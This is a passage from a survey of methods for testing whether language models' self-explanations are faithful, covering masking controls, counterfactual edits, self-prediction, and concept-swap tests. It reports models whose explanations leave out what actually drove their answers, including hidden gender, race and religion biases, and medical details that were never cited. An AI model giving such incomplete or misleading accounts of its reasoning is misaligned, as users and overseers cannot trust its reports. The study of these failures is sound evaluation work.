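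The two kinds of error mislead people differently. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and gives 110 as a reading that would have changed its answer to low risk. Suppose its answer actually changes at 125. The explanation is then true, but it makes a low-risk rating look harder to reach than it is. If the model had given 130 instead, a clinician might prescribe a drug to lower the man's blood pressure slightly, and the model would still classify him as high risk.

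### Looking for the cause

Mayne and colleagues considered three things a model needs to succeed: a stable boundary, the ability to compare distances, and the ability to predict its own answers.

If a model's answers near the boundary changed from one run to the next, "the nearest flip" would have no fixed meaning. To check for this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, with more random sampling. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the main test, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. Counting all the others as successes would raise Llama's validity on the income data only from 15% to about 23%. Noise therefore can't explain most of its failures, though the researchers checked only this model and this dataset.

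For the second requirement, each model saw a house and four alternatives, and had to pick the one closest to it by Gower's distance. Guessing would give 25%. The three reasoning models (o3 and the two R1 models) scored between 98% and 100%, and the other four between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic may have held back the weaker group, but it can't be the main problem, because the larger R1 model scored 99.8% here and only 10% for validity on the income data, while Claude scored 71% here and 67% for validity.

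That leaves self-prediction, a model's ability to work out what it would answer to an input it hasn't been asked about. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the larger R1 model's reasoning traces, the working it writes before it answers, from the house price task. The model compared candidate edits sensibly but never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house. Instead it reasoned about houses in general, with remarks such as "More bathrooms usually mean a higher price", or referred to the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect.

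The researchers then used a six-step prompt that had the model propose an edit, imagine seeing the revised house in a new conversation, predict its own answer, and use that prediction to move the edit closer to the original house or further from it. The model had to do this for at least five candidates and choose the smallest one it predicted would work. Validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, a gain of about 30 houses out of 1,600, but excess distance got slightly worse, rising from 0.025 to 0.033.

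In one trace from this experiment, the model started with a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms. It decided, "based on my internal model", that taking off 500 square feet would probably bring the price under $1.5 million. (It also forgot to divide the distance by four, the number of features. That doesn't affect which single change is smallest, but Mayne and colleagues say that all the calculations they reviewed were correct.)

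If the model's only problem had been that it didn't think to predict its own answers, telling it to do so should have helped much more. The researchers had the impression that its predictions were often wrong, although they didn't measure how often. It's more likely that the model couldn't predict its answers accurately enough, whether or not it tried. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

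### Other tests of self-prediction

Later work mostly supports the view that models are poor at this. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", on a log-odds scale, with and without the person's race and gender. Including those details moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average. When the researchers asked it to answer as it would have without knowing the details, its answers were 9.24 away from those it gave when the details were left out. The same request also moved Qwen further from the answers it gave without the details, increasing the gap from 1.34 to 5.46.

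Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user's pushback. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. Frontier models showed no clear advantage specific to predicting themselves.

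Some evidence points the other way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But in the same experiments, models were barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, a task that seems closer to what a minimal edit requires.

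*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped observers predict newer models' answers, and that a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and a mostly different group of colleagues took this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is compatible with the 2025 results, because an explanation that mentions age and cholesterol can help an observer predict the next patient's result even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change. The newer study also didn't ask for minimal edits.

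### Training instead of prompting

Mayne and colleagues thought that accurate self-prediction would probably need new training objectives, and several groups have since tried such objectives. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict whether removing part of an input would change an answer, and what the new answer would be. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the experiments from the CHIVE pipeline to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on.

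However, they only did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each could predict the other as well as the other could predict itself, so the training seems to have taught facts about a model's behaviour that any model could learn. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when training changes a model's behaviour, the model's explanations follow the new behaviour, even though its training examples describe the old one.

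In all three projects, the model makes predictions about an edit that somebody else chose. Finding the smallest edit is harder because the model has to make many such predictions and get them right near the boundary, where the answer is least obvious.

*Macro*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the most direct reply to Mayne and colleagues. It attributes the trade-off to methods that rely on prompting and do nothing to keep edits small. The researchers had four open models, with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters, write several edits for each text. They scored each edit on whether it changed the answer, how decisively it did so, and how much of the original it kept. They then trained each model to prefer its best edit to its worst.

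Compared with prompting, validity rose by an average of 12.55% and similarity to the original by 3.13%, both in relative terms. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 50% to 64% validity when sorting Bible verses by topic, so over a third of its edits still failed. The researchers also reproduced both failures that Mayne and colleagues had found. When they left out the score for changing the answer, the edits got smaller but validity dropped by about 12 points. When they left out the score for keeping the text, validity rose but the edits became far too large.

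Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that training can improve validity without making edits larger. They don't show that the edits are close to minimal, because the study used free text, where the smallest edit that would change the answer is unknown. They also don't show that the models got better at predicting their own behavior, since the models might simply have learned which kinds of edit tend to work.

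### How far the grid results carry

Complete datasets include unrealistic cases, such as 17-year-olds with doctorates and 500-square-foot houses with five bedrooms, and each counts as much as an ordinary case. A model may not answer consistently on such inputs. The test also allowed only two answers, so it doesn't show what happens when an edit can overshoot into a third.

The results for o3 need extra caution because it always answers with some randomness, and the researchers recorded only one answer per input. If o3 changed its answer by chance on an input close to the original, that input would count as the nearest flip and make o3's edits look larger than necessary.

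Mayne and colleagues argue that because models fail on such simple data, they will probably also fail on more complex data. That seems right for records with more features but is less clear for ordinary text, where a model can replace "awful" with "superb" without knowing exactly where its answer would change. Kalyvas and colleagues found that edits to free text mostly stayed close to the original, including those by larger models, which usually succeeded in changing their own answers. The trade-off may be milder for free text, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the smallest edit that would change the answer.

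The models in the 2025 study are also much less capable than today's, and no later study appears to have repeated the complete test on newer ones. Repeating it wouldn't be expensive, since the code is public and all three datasets together need about 16,400 short replies per model.

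## Controls, and the ways a test can mislead

A pass rate alone doesn't show whether the explanations were good. If a model answers "unknown" for 60% of reviews once a tester masks the words it named, it may have named the right words, or it may answer "unknown" whenever any words are masked. To find out, the tester runs a control, which repeats the test with something else, such as random words, in place of the explanation. The further the explanation outperforms the control, the stronger the evidence in its favour.

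### What can go wrong

An unfaithful explanation can pass these tests if the model redacts nearly everything, answers "unknown" whenever it sees any masked text, or makes an edit that any competent writer would make.

A faithful explanation can also fail the test. If a review calls a film "wonderful", "moving" and "superb", any one of these words may be enough for a positive label, so masking one doesn't change the label. The model may also guess the masked word from the rest of the sentence. And if its answers vary between runs, chance can change the test result in either direction.

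| Problem | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model redacts nearly everything | Unfaithful explanation passes | Mask equally many random words |
| The model answers "unknown" at any mask | Unfaithful explanation passes | Mask equally many random words |
| Any competent writer would make the edit | Unfaithful explanation passes | Substitute another model's edit |
| Several words are each enough | Faithful explanation fails | Mask the words the model did not name |
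| The model guesses the missing words | Faithful explanation fails | Mask the words it did not name, then the whole text |
| Answers vary between runs | Either | Repeat the unaltered question |

### Masking random words

As a control, if a model named six words, the tester masks six random words instead and asks the question again in a fresh session. A model that reacts to any mask will answer "unknown" about as often as it did when its chosen words were masked. The same is true of a model that redacted 90 words out of 100, because 90 random masks leave just as little to read. Madsen and colleagues describe no such control in the body of their paper, so it is unclear how much the choice of words contributed to their pass rates.

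Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a whole method around this comparison. They keep the words that an explanation picks out, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the model's confidence survives:

retention = (confidence with the chosen words only − confidence with no text) ÷ (confidence with the full text − confidence with no text)

In their example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. Its confidence is 72% with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% with no text, so retention is 0.22 ÷ 0.28 = 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the chosen words have higher retention than 46 of the 50 sets, their win rate is 92%.

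Basu and Chakraborty tested two methods that calculate word importance from a network's internals, not self-explanations, on seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the chosen words beat random ones less than half the time. The researchers call these cases "anti-faithful", which seems too strong for most of them, since only two had win rates below 40%. Ties also count as losses. In a five-word sentence where the method picks one word, a random draw picks the same word a fifth of the time, so a method no better than chance would win only 40% of its comparisons.

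A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers can adapt their significance test to a single review. With *M* random sets, the probability of doing this well by luck is:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (*M* + 1)

Suppose the model answers "unknown" when the named words are masked, but also does so for 3 of 19 random sets of words, each masked separately. Then *p* = 4/20 = 0.2, which is weak evidence that the named words matter more than random ones. An average over many reviews usually needs only one random set per review.

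Random words are an easy control to beat, because many of them will be words like "of" and "the". Eftekharizadeh (2026) found a similar problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, which searched inside models for a pattern of activity that carried a misleading hint into their explanations. In one model, editing the best candidate had a larger effect than editing a random pattern with matching geometry. But a pattern fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it had nothing to do with the hint. A comparable control for a word list would be to mask the words that the same model says matter most to another question, such as the film's genre.

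A control can also be too hard to beat, which can make explanations look almost worthless. In the financial-advisor task, Pawar and colleagues found that the three client details a model named had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring details it had not named. The gap is small partly because the researchers picked the unnamed details from 15 candidates after seeing their scores. Each score rested on only three runs, so this selection favored details that scored high by luck. The comparison is a reasonable check on whether the model found the *strongest* details. A test of whether its choices were better than chance should use three unnamed details drawn at random, which would probably score much lower.

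### An example where the control changes the verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each classify 150 film reviews correctly and name about five words per review. The table shows how often each model answers "unknown" afterwards.

| What the tester masks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the question is repeated) | 3 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| The named words | 90 (60%) | 45 (30%) |
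| Equally many random words | 81 (54%) | 6 (4%) |
| Everything except the named words | 147 (98%) | 30 (20%) |

Pass rates alone can mislead when comparing two models' explanations. Model A's explanations pass 60% of the time and model B's pass 30%, but randomly chosen words pass 54% of the time for model A and only 4% for model B. The models' choice of words therefore adds 6 percentage points for model A and 26 for model B.

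Comparing the two kinds of masking review by review shows how easily chance could produce these differences. Suppose that for model A, 75 reviews passed both ways, 15 passed only with the named words masked, and 6 passed only with random words masked. Only the 21 reviews with different results matter here, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. For model B, the split might be 41 to 2, which would almost never occur by chance.

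The last row supports the same conclusion. If model B gave its original label for the other 120 reviews, the words it named were usually enough to produce its answer. Model A nearly always answered "unknown", which is consistent with it reacting to the masks themselves.

### When several words are each enough

Model B still failed on 105 of its 150 reviews. Redundancy might explain many of these failures. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains either "wonderful" or "superb", and this review contains both:

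| "wonderful" | "superb" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | Positive |
| Masked | Visible | Positive |
| Visible | Masked | Positive |
| Masked | Masked | Unknown |

Suppose a text contains two words, one of them "wonderful", and either is enough for the model to answer "positive". Masking either word alone has no effect, so a test that masks one word at a time would make both look irrelevant, even though the answer depends on nothing else. If the model named "wonderful", the tester can mask everything except that word. The answer stays positive, which shows that the word can support the answer without being necessary.

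An unchanged answer after masking is weaker evidence than a changed one. If "wonderful" is masked, "superb" would be enough to produce the same answer, even if the model had relied only on "wonderful" the first time. A tester can learn more by masking in rounds, asking the model for the most important remaining words each time the answer stays the same. If the answer changes after masking ten words chosen this way, but only after masking forty chosen at random, the model's lists were informative but incomplete.

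Redundancy also means that testing whether a factor is necessary, by removing it, can't replace testing whether it is sufficient, by keeping it. When Pawar and colleagues ranked each model's three named factors by necessity and by sufficiency, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisors, depending on the model, and at 0.38 to 0.87 for the risky prompts.

### Missing words the model can guess

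A language model, like most people, could guess a suitable word for the gap in "It was a [REDACTED] film and I want my two hours back". If it does, it will still answer "negative", even though "terrible" drove its original answer. The tester can prevent the guess by masking the words the model didn't name as important, which removes the context it needs, or by replacing "terrible" with a bland word such as "long", which leaves no gap to fill.

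Sometimes a model answers without using the text. Masking the entire text reveals its default answer. For example, Gemma-2B labelled every fully masked food recall "biological". The tester can then restrict the test to texts where the original answer differs from the default, or at least report those texts separately from the rest.

### Answers that change by themselves

Repeating the unaltered question shows how often the answer changes on its own. If it changes 10% of the time when the question is repeated and 14% of the time after masking, the masking accounts for about 4 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh used a similar baseline for hints that named a wrong option. Three models chose that option about 22% of the time without the hint. The hint raised the rate by 64 to 68 points, so the raw rate would have overstated the hint's effect by about 22 points.

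Pawar and colleagues ran a related check on two Claude models. In the prompt-risk task, they replaced a suspicious passage with another of the same type, such as one jailbreak attempt with another. The risk rating changed about 31% of the time, whether the model had ranked that factor first, second or third. When they replaced the top-ranked passage with one of a contrasting type, the rating changed 71% of the time. So a change in nearly a third of cases may be normal for this task, where even a one-point shift on a five-point scale counts. Some of the changes after same-type replacements may have been justified, because two jailbreak attempts can differ in seriousness.

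Explanations vary too. When Pawar and colleagues asked again for a top three, about 24% of the positions changed if models chose from a fixed list of names. If models could use their own words, 93% changed for the advisors and 86% for the risky prompts, though rephrasing accounts for some of that. A tester who collects one explanation per input is testing only one of those the model might have given, so it is better to collect several and test each one.

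### Another model's list or edit

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Sarkar argues that self-explanations are "outputs like any other" and give no privileged view of the answer they explain. An other-model control can test this. The tester shows a second model the same text and the first model's answer, asks it for a list of important words or an edit that would change the answer, and tries the result on the first model. If the second model's explanations work as well as the first model's own, the test gives no evidence that the first model used special knowledge of itself.

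The explanation could still be right, because the words it names may affect the answer. Someone who only wants to know what a decision depends on can use the explanation regardless of who wrote it. The control matters when people claim that a model is reporting on itself.

The control seems especially important for edits. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models changed their own answers more often with their edits, and that more of those edits fell on passages people had marked as evidence. They concluded that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But models that are better at writing would also show both trends. The body of the paper describes no test with another model's edits that would separate the two explanations.

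Mayne and colleagues ran this control for written explanations in their 2026 study, and the models' own explanations helped observers more than other models' did. This is evidence against Sarkar's view, but it may not apply to word lists, which contain much less information.

The control is also less informative for word lists, because different models often produce similar ones. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, the factors named by pairs of models had an average overlap of 0.68 for the advisor task and 0.73 for the risky prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. When two lists are identical, their test results will differ only by chance, so a tester should look separately at the inputs where the lists disagree.

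### The objection that models never read text with holes

Text with words removed is out of distribution, so a model may change its answer because of the gaps themselves, regardless of which words are missing. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem for image classifiers in 2019, and Hase and colleagues discussed it in 2021.

Random masking removes only part of the problem. The random version of the text has just as many gaps, but losing "awful" may disrupt a sentence differently from losing "the". Basu and Chakraborty's results show how much this can matter. Besides deleting the unchosen words, they tried replacing them with runs of words from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that gave away the label. They treated the random sets the same way each time.

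| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

All three rows concern words chosen by the models' attention weights. The Llama result on sentence pairs goes from very good to worse than chance. On long reviews the gap is reversed, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves almost nothing readable. These are extreme cases, and the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. But a tester can't know in advance which cases will be extreme or which method will score higher, so it makes sense to try both methods.

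One reply to the objection is to announce the masks in the prompt, as Madsen and colleagues do. Basu and Chakraborty found that masks could be far worse than deletion for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On 100 short reviews, its win rate with attention was 60% when words were deleted and 13% when they were replaced with either of two technical placeholder symbols. GPT-2 can't follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about a modern chatbot that has just read what [REDACTED] means, but it does show that masks aren't automatically harmless.

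Retraining is a more thorough way to keep redacted text from being unfamiliar to the model. Researchers also remove the supposedly important words from the training texts, train a new model on them, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe unfamiliar inputs as a major concern with tests that skip this step. However, the result applies to the new model, which may have learned to use clues that the original ignored. A milder version adapts the existing model to altered inputs, as Madsen did with RoBERTa, but few testers can do that to a chatbot. The retrained model might also explain itself differently, which is a further problem when testing self-explanations.

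The remaining reply to the objection is to replace details with natural values instead of blanking them out. Pawar and colleagues changed client details to contrasting values, such as a low income to a high one, and compared this with writing [UNKNOWN]. For the factors that two Claude models ranked first, second and third, average necessity was 0.62, 0.44 and 0.32 with contrasting values, and 0.53, 0.34 and 0.25 with [UNKNOWN], so the order was the same. Writing [UNKNOWN] also changed fewer answers than the contrasting values did. The objection predicts the opposite, though a contrasting value is probably also a bigger change than a missing one.

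Mayne and colleagues used only real records, choosing pairs that differed in at most two features, after finding that altering breast cancer records could produce medically inconsistent patients. Pairing real records works for tables of data, but two real film reviews are unlikely to differ by only one word. Replacement words for free text have to come from another source, and they can introduce new opinions. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "slow" and "familiar" replaced the words around "gorgeous" and "seductive", which could make a review more negative.

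### Sufficiency under the model's own beliefs

Any replacement text involves a choice about what else the input might have been. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, make that choice explicit. They call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for how the model produced its output. In terms of probabilities, it is sufficient when

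*p*(answer | original input) = average of *p*(answer | *x′*) over inputs *x′* that could have the same explanation

Whether an explanation counts as sufficient can provably depend on which inputs the test averages over, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation. For example, suppose a model labels a review positive and explains that the reviewer called the film "sick". That explanation would be sufficient among reviews of skateboarding videos if the word almost always goes with a positive label there, but insufficient among reviews of horror films, where it might go with either label.

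A language model can read any text, so there is no obvious set of inputs to use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the model supply the set in four steps.

1. The model answers the question about the original input.
2. The model explains its answer.
3. Given the explanation, the same model writes alternative inputs that could have led to it.
4. The model answers the original question for each alternative, and the researchers compare those answers with the original one.

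The result is a score called SCSuff, short for self-consistent sufficiency. The method works on free-text explanations, including those that don't name specific words, and leaves no gaps in the input. Unlike tests with planted hints, it doesn't require the tester to guess in advance what might have influenced the model. Where such targeted tests were possible, SCSuff's results agreed with theirs.

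The models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models themselves had chosen the alternative inputs. Scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its outputs, though another version of the abstract, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, describes the scores and these factors as uncorrelated. The researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token, so it may be possible to flag poor explanations without running the whole test.

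A low SCSuff score seems more informative than a high one. If a model explains a positive label by saying that the review praised the acting, and then writes only glowing reviews as alternatives, its answers will stay positive and the explanation will score well. The test would miss real reviews that praise the acting but pan everything else. A low score can also mislead, because the model may write alternatives that don't fit the explanation. An other-model control would help here too. If alternatives written by a second model from the same explanation give a very different score, the result depends on which model wrote them.

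### Whether these tests suit self-explanations at all

In an opinion paper with no experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. They argue that language models violate three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified as underlying tests of faithfulness.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that variation between runs undermines this assumption, but a tester can measure the variation by repeating the unaltered question and collecting several explanations. Testing is still suitable, though it requires more runs.

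Testers also assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Language models can react to trivial changes, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma may be enough to change an answer. Random masking also measures this sensitivity, because random masks make trivial changes too. If 10% of answers change no matter which words the tester masks, the control will show it. This works for averages over many inputs, but for a single review, a tester would need to mask many random sets of words to be confident that the words the model named mattered more than others.

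They also object to the assumption that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Redundant words plainly don't contribute independently. But masking all the named words together, or keeping them all, doesn't require them to be independent, so the objection is much stronger against tests that delete one word at a time and rank the effects.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows, for example by still giving a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. They concede that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model had attributed its answer to words it didn't need. That greatly weakens the objection, but a model may still have used the words when they were there and relied on its prior knowledge only when they were missing. Masking the whole text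 helps to identify such cases.

Their concern about edits is harder to address. A model's own edits may contain patterns that it recognises, and models are known to favour text they wrote, so an edit might pass the test for reasons unrelated to its content. Testing the model on another model's edits would show whether its own edits have an advantage, but not whether that advantage comes from self-knowledge or self-recognition. Having a second model paraphrase the edit before the final question might separate the two. None of these controls addresses Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency.

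Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to look beyond faithfulness and ask whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness, and they don't offer a replacement for the tests they criticise. Their best advice is to account for random variation and prompt sensitivity, which is a reason to run the controls.

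## Finding influences the model did not report

Masking the words a model named shows whether those words mattered, but not whether anything else did. Suppose a hiring model cites a candidate's experience, and its decision changes when a tester masks the experience. The explanation passes the test, even though the candidate's gender may have mattered just as much. The tester had no reason to alter the gender because the explanation didn't mention it.

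A sufficiency test, which keeps only the words the model named, can show that something is missing from the model's report but not what it is. Pawar and colleagues could look for unreported influences because their client profiles had 18 labelled fields, and they altered each one. Ordinary text isn't divided into labelled fields, so the tester first has to work out what might have influenced the answer.

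### Unsound and incomplete explanations

An explanation is unsound if it names something that didn't influence the answer and incomplete if it leaves out something that did, and it can be both at once.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. The candidates were a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 of 100 replies. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100 replies.

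Gender clearly influenced the answers, but none of the 200 explanations mentioned it, so they were incomplete. Most cited the candidates' traits or skills (85% before the swap and 83% after), and many cited age (62% before and 72% after).

The references to age may also be unsound. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 preferred the 26-year-old for her energy and stamina, and in another it preferred the 54-year-old for her experience. Across both versions, it chose the younger candidate 52% of the time, so everything apart from gender nearly cancelled out. This experiment can't show whether age had no effect or favoured one candidate while the traits favoured the other. Swapping only the ages would help to separate these possibilities. If the answers stayed the same, the references to age would be unsound.

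Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, sort explanations in a similar way. They insert a word or phrase into a question, then record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion:

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| It changed the answer | Faithful | Incomplete |
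| It didn't change the answer | Unsound | Faithful |

Some earlier tests counted only insertions that changed the answer, so a model could pass by mentioning every insertion. Cheah and colleagues instead measure the correlation, across a whole dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentions it, so a model gets no credit for mentioning everything.

Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete explanation is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a few sentences can't capture everything in a computation spread across a whole network, so an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is wrong. They planted hints in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of explanations didn't mention it,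 whatever the model, dataset or type of hint. But when they sampled 16 explanations per question, a small Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time, while two Llama models did so less than 50% of the time. Extra samples hardly increased mentions of hints given as metadata or as black squares beside an answer.

This is good evidence that some omissions happen by chance, but most users read only one explanation. More samples would not have helped much in the nursing example, where none of the 200 explanations mentioned gender.

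### Altering one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues generalized the gender swap into a method that works on concepts (pieces of information such as the candidates' ages) rather than single words.

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into broad categories such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change one concept and keep the rest. It either removes the information or replaces it, for example by swapping two people's genders.
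3. The model being tested answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times, giving its reasoning before each answer.
4. The researchers estimate how far each change shifted the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and records which concepts they present as reasons.

To measure the shift, they compare the share of replies that gave each answer before the change (*p*) and after it (*p′*):

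effect = average over rewritten versions of [sum over answers of *p′* × ln(*p′* ÷ *p*)]

The effect is zero if the shares stay the same, and it has no upper limit. For the gender swap in the nursing example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.42.

With only 50 replies per version, the raw shares are noisy, and the formula fails if an answer never appears for the original question. The researchers therefore fitted one statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. This means the estimate for one question partly depends on the others.

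The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from a social-bias benchmark and 30 from medical licensing exams. For the medical questions they only removed concepts, because they couldn't easily judge what a changed test result would imply.

### What the explanations left out

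The table shows some of the clearest omissions, each beside a concept that the same explanations always cited.

| Question | Model | Left out | Effect | Cited in | Always cited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bake-sale helper is incompetent? | GPT-4o | Wealth | 0.64 | 0% | Their tasks | 0.03 |
| Which bake-sale helper is incompetent? | GPT-3.5 | Wealth | 0.28 | 2% | Their tasks | 0.37 |
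| Who was calm after the party? | Claude | Gender | 0.63 | 0% | Their actions | 0.19 |
| Who was trying to buy drugs? | GPT-4o | Race and gender | 1.24 | 0% | Their actions | 0.07 |
| How to treat a patient with anorexia? | Claude | Her mental status | 0.32 | 0% | Vital signs | 0.07 |
| Which drug caused a man's confusion? | Claude | His cold apartment | 1.32 | 16% | Physical exam | 0.05 |
| Which artery is blocked? | Claude | Symptoms | 0.38 | 12% | Imaging | 0.13 |

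In the bake-sale question, a low-income man asks for help with measurements while a rich man checks the oven. Both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. But when the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help, so the mention of wealth had contributed to their "undetermined" answers. Claude did much the same with the party question, choosing the person who was talking softly 26% of the time when the question gave the two people's genders and 84% of the time when it didn't. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgments about people.

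Other omissions hid bias. The drugs question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time in the original question, but more than three times as often when the rewritten question made that person a Black man. Some biases went against the stereotype. For example, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

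The omissions in the medical explanations could mislead a doctor. Claude recommended cognitive-behavioural therapy for the patient with anorexia, but switched to in-patient psychiatric care when the question no longer said she was alert and oriented. The switch may be sensible, but Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs and never her mental status.

On the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 had an overall faithfulness score of 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested only on these questions, scored 0.81. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. With 30 questions per task, these scores are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, the 90% interval on the social-bias questions was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

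A model can also score well despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. Its omissions also hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often hid caution, so an employer might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

The method gives some explanations high scores. Five of the social-bias questions had clear answers, such as who stayed in the car when one person got out and the other remained in the driver's seat. On those questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude each averaged 0.95.

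Its evidence of omissions is stronger than its evidence of unsound claims. Claude always cited the patient's anorexia, but removing the word "anorexic" had an effect of only 0.04. The rest of the question still described a patient who refused meals and insisted she was fat, so Claude could easily infer the diagnosis. Redundant information like this can make a sound explanation look unsound, but it doesn't make a concept with no influence look influential.

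A rewrite that changes more than the intended concept could distort the measured effect. The researchers found errors in 6% of the social-bias rewrites they sampled and 10% of the medical ones, though they checked every rewrite behind their individual examples. In the drugs question, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race but also changed gender, so the effect of 1.24 reflects both changes.

In 54% of its explanations on the drugs question, Claude cited the people's race and gender as a reason not to choose between them, but it also declined to choose when the question left out those details. The explanations may still be sound, because the lack of evidence and the risk of stereotyping could each have been enough to make Claude decline.

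### Searching for smaller effects

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unreported influences in far more cases: 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A helper model read 30 applications from each set and proposed details that might affect the decision. The researchers then made two versions of each application, one emphasising the detail and one reducing or removing it. They flagged a detail if it shifted a model's decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

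In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points without reporting it, though the versions differed in little more than names and pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. A 3.7-point difference would be hard to detect in a study of 30 questions.

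To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain details without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 biases planted this way. It can miss any influence that the helper model doesn't suggest, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model's explanations are complete.

### Testing models whose weights are known

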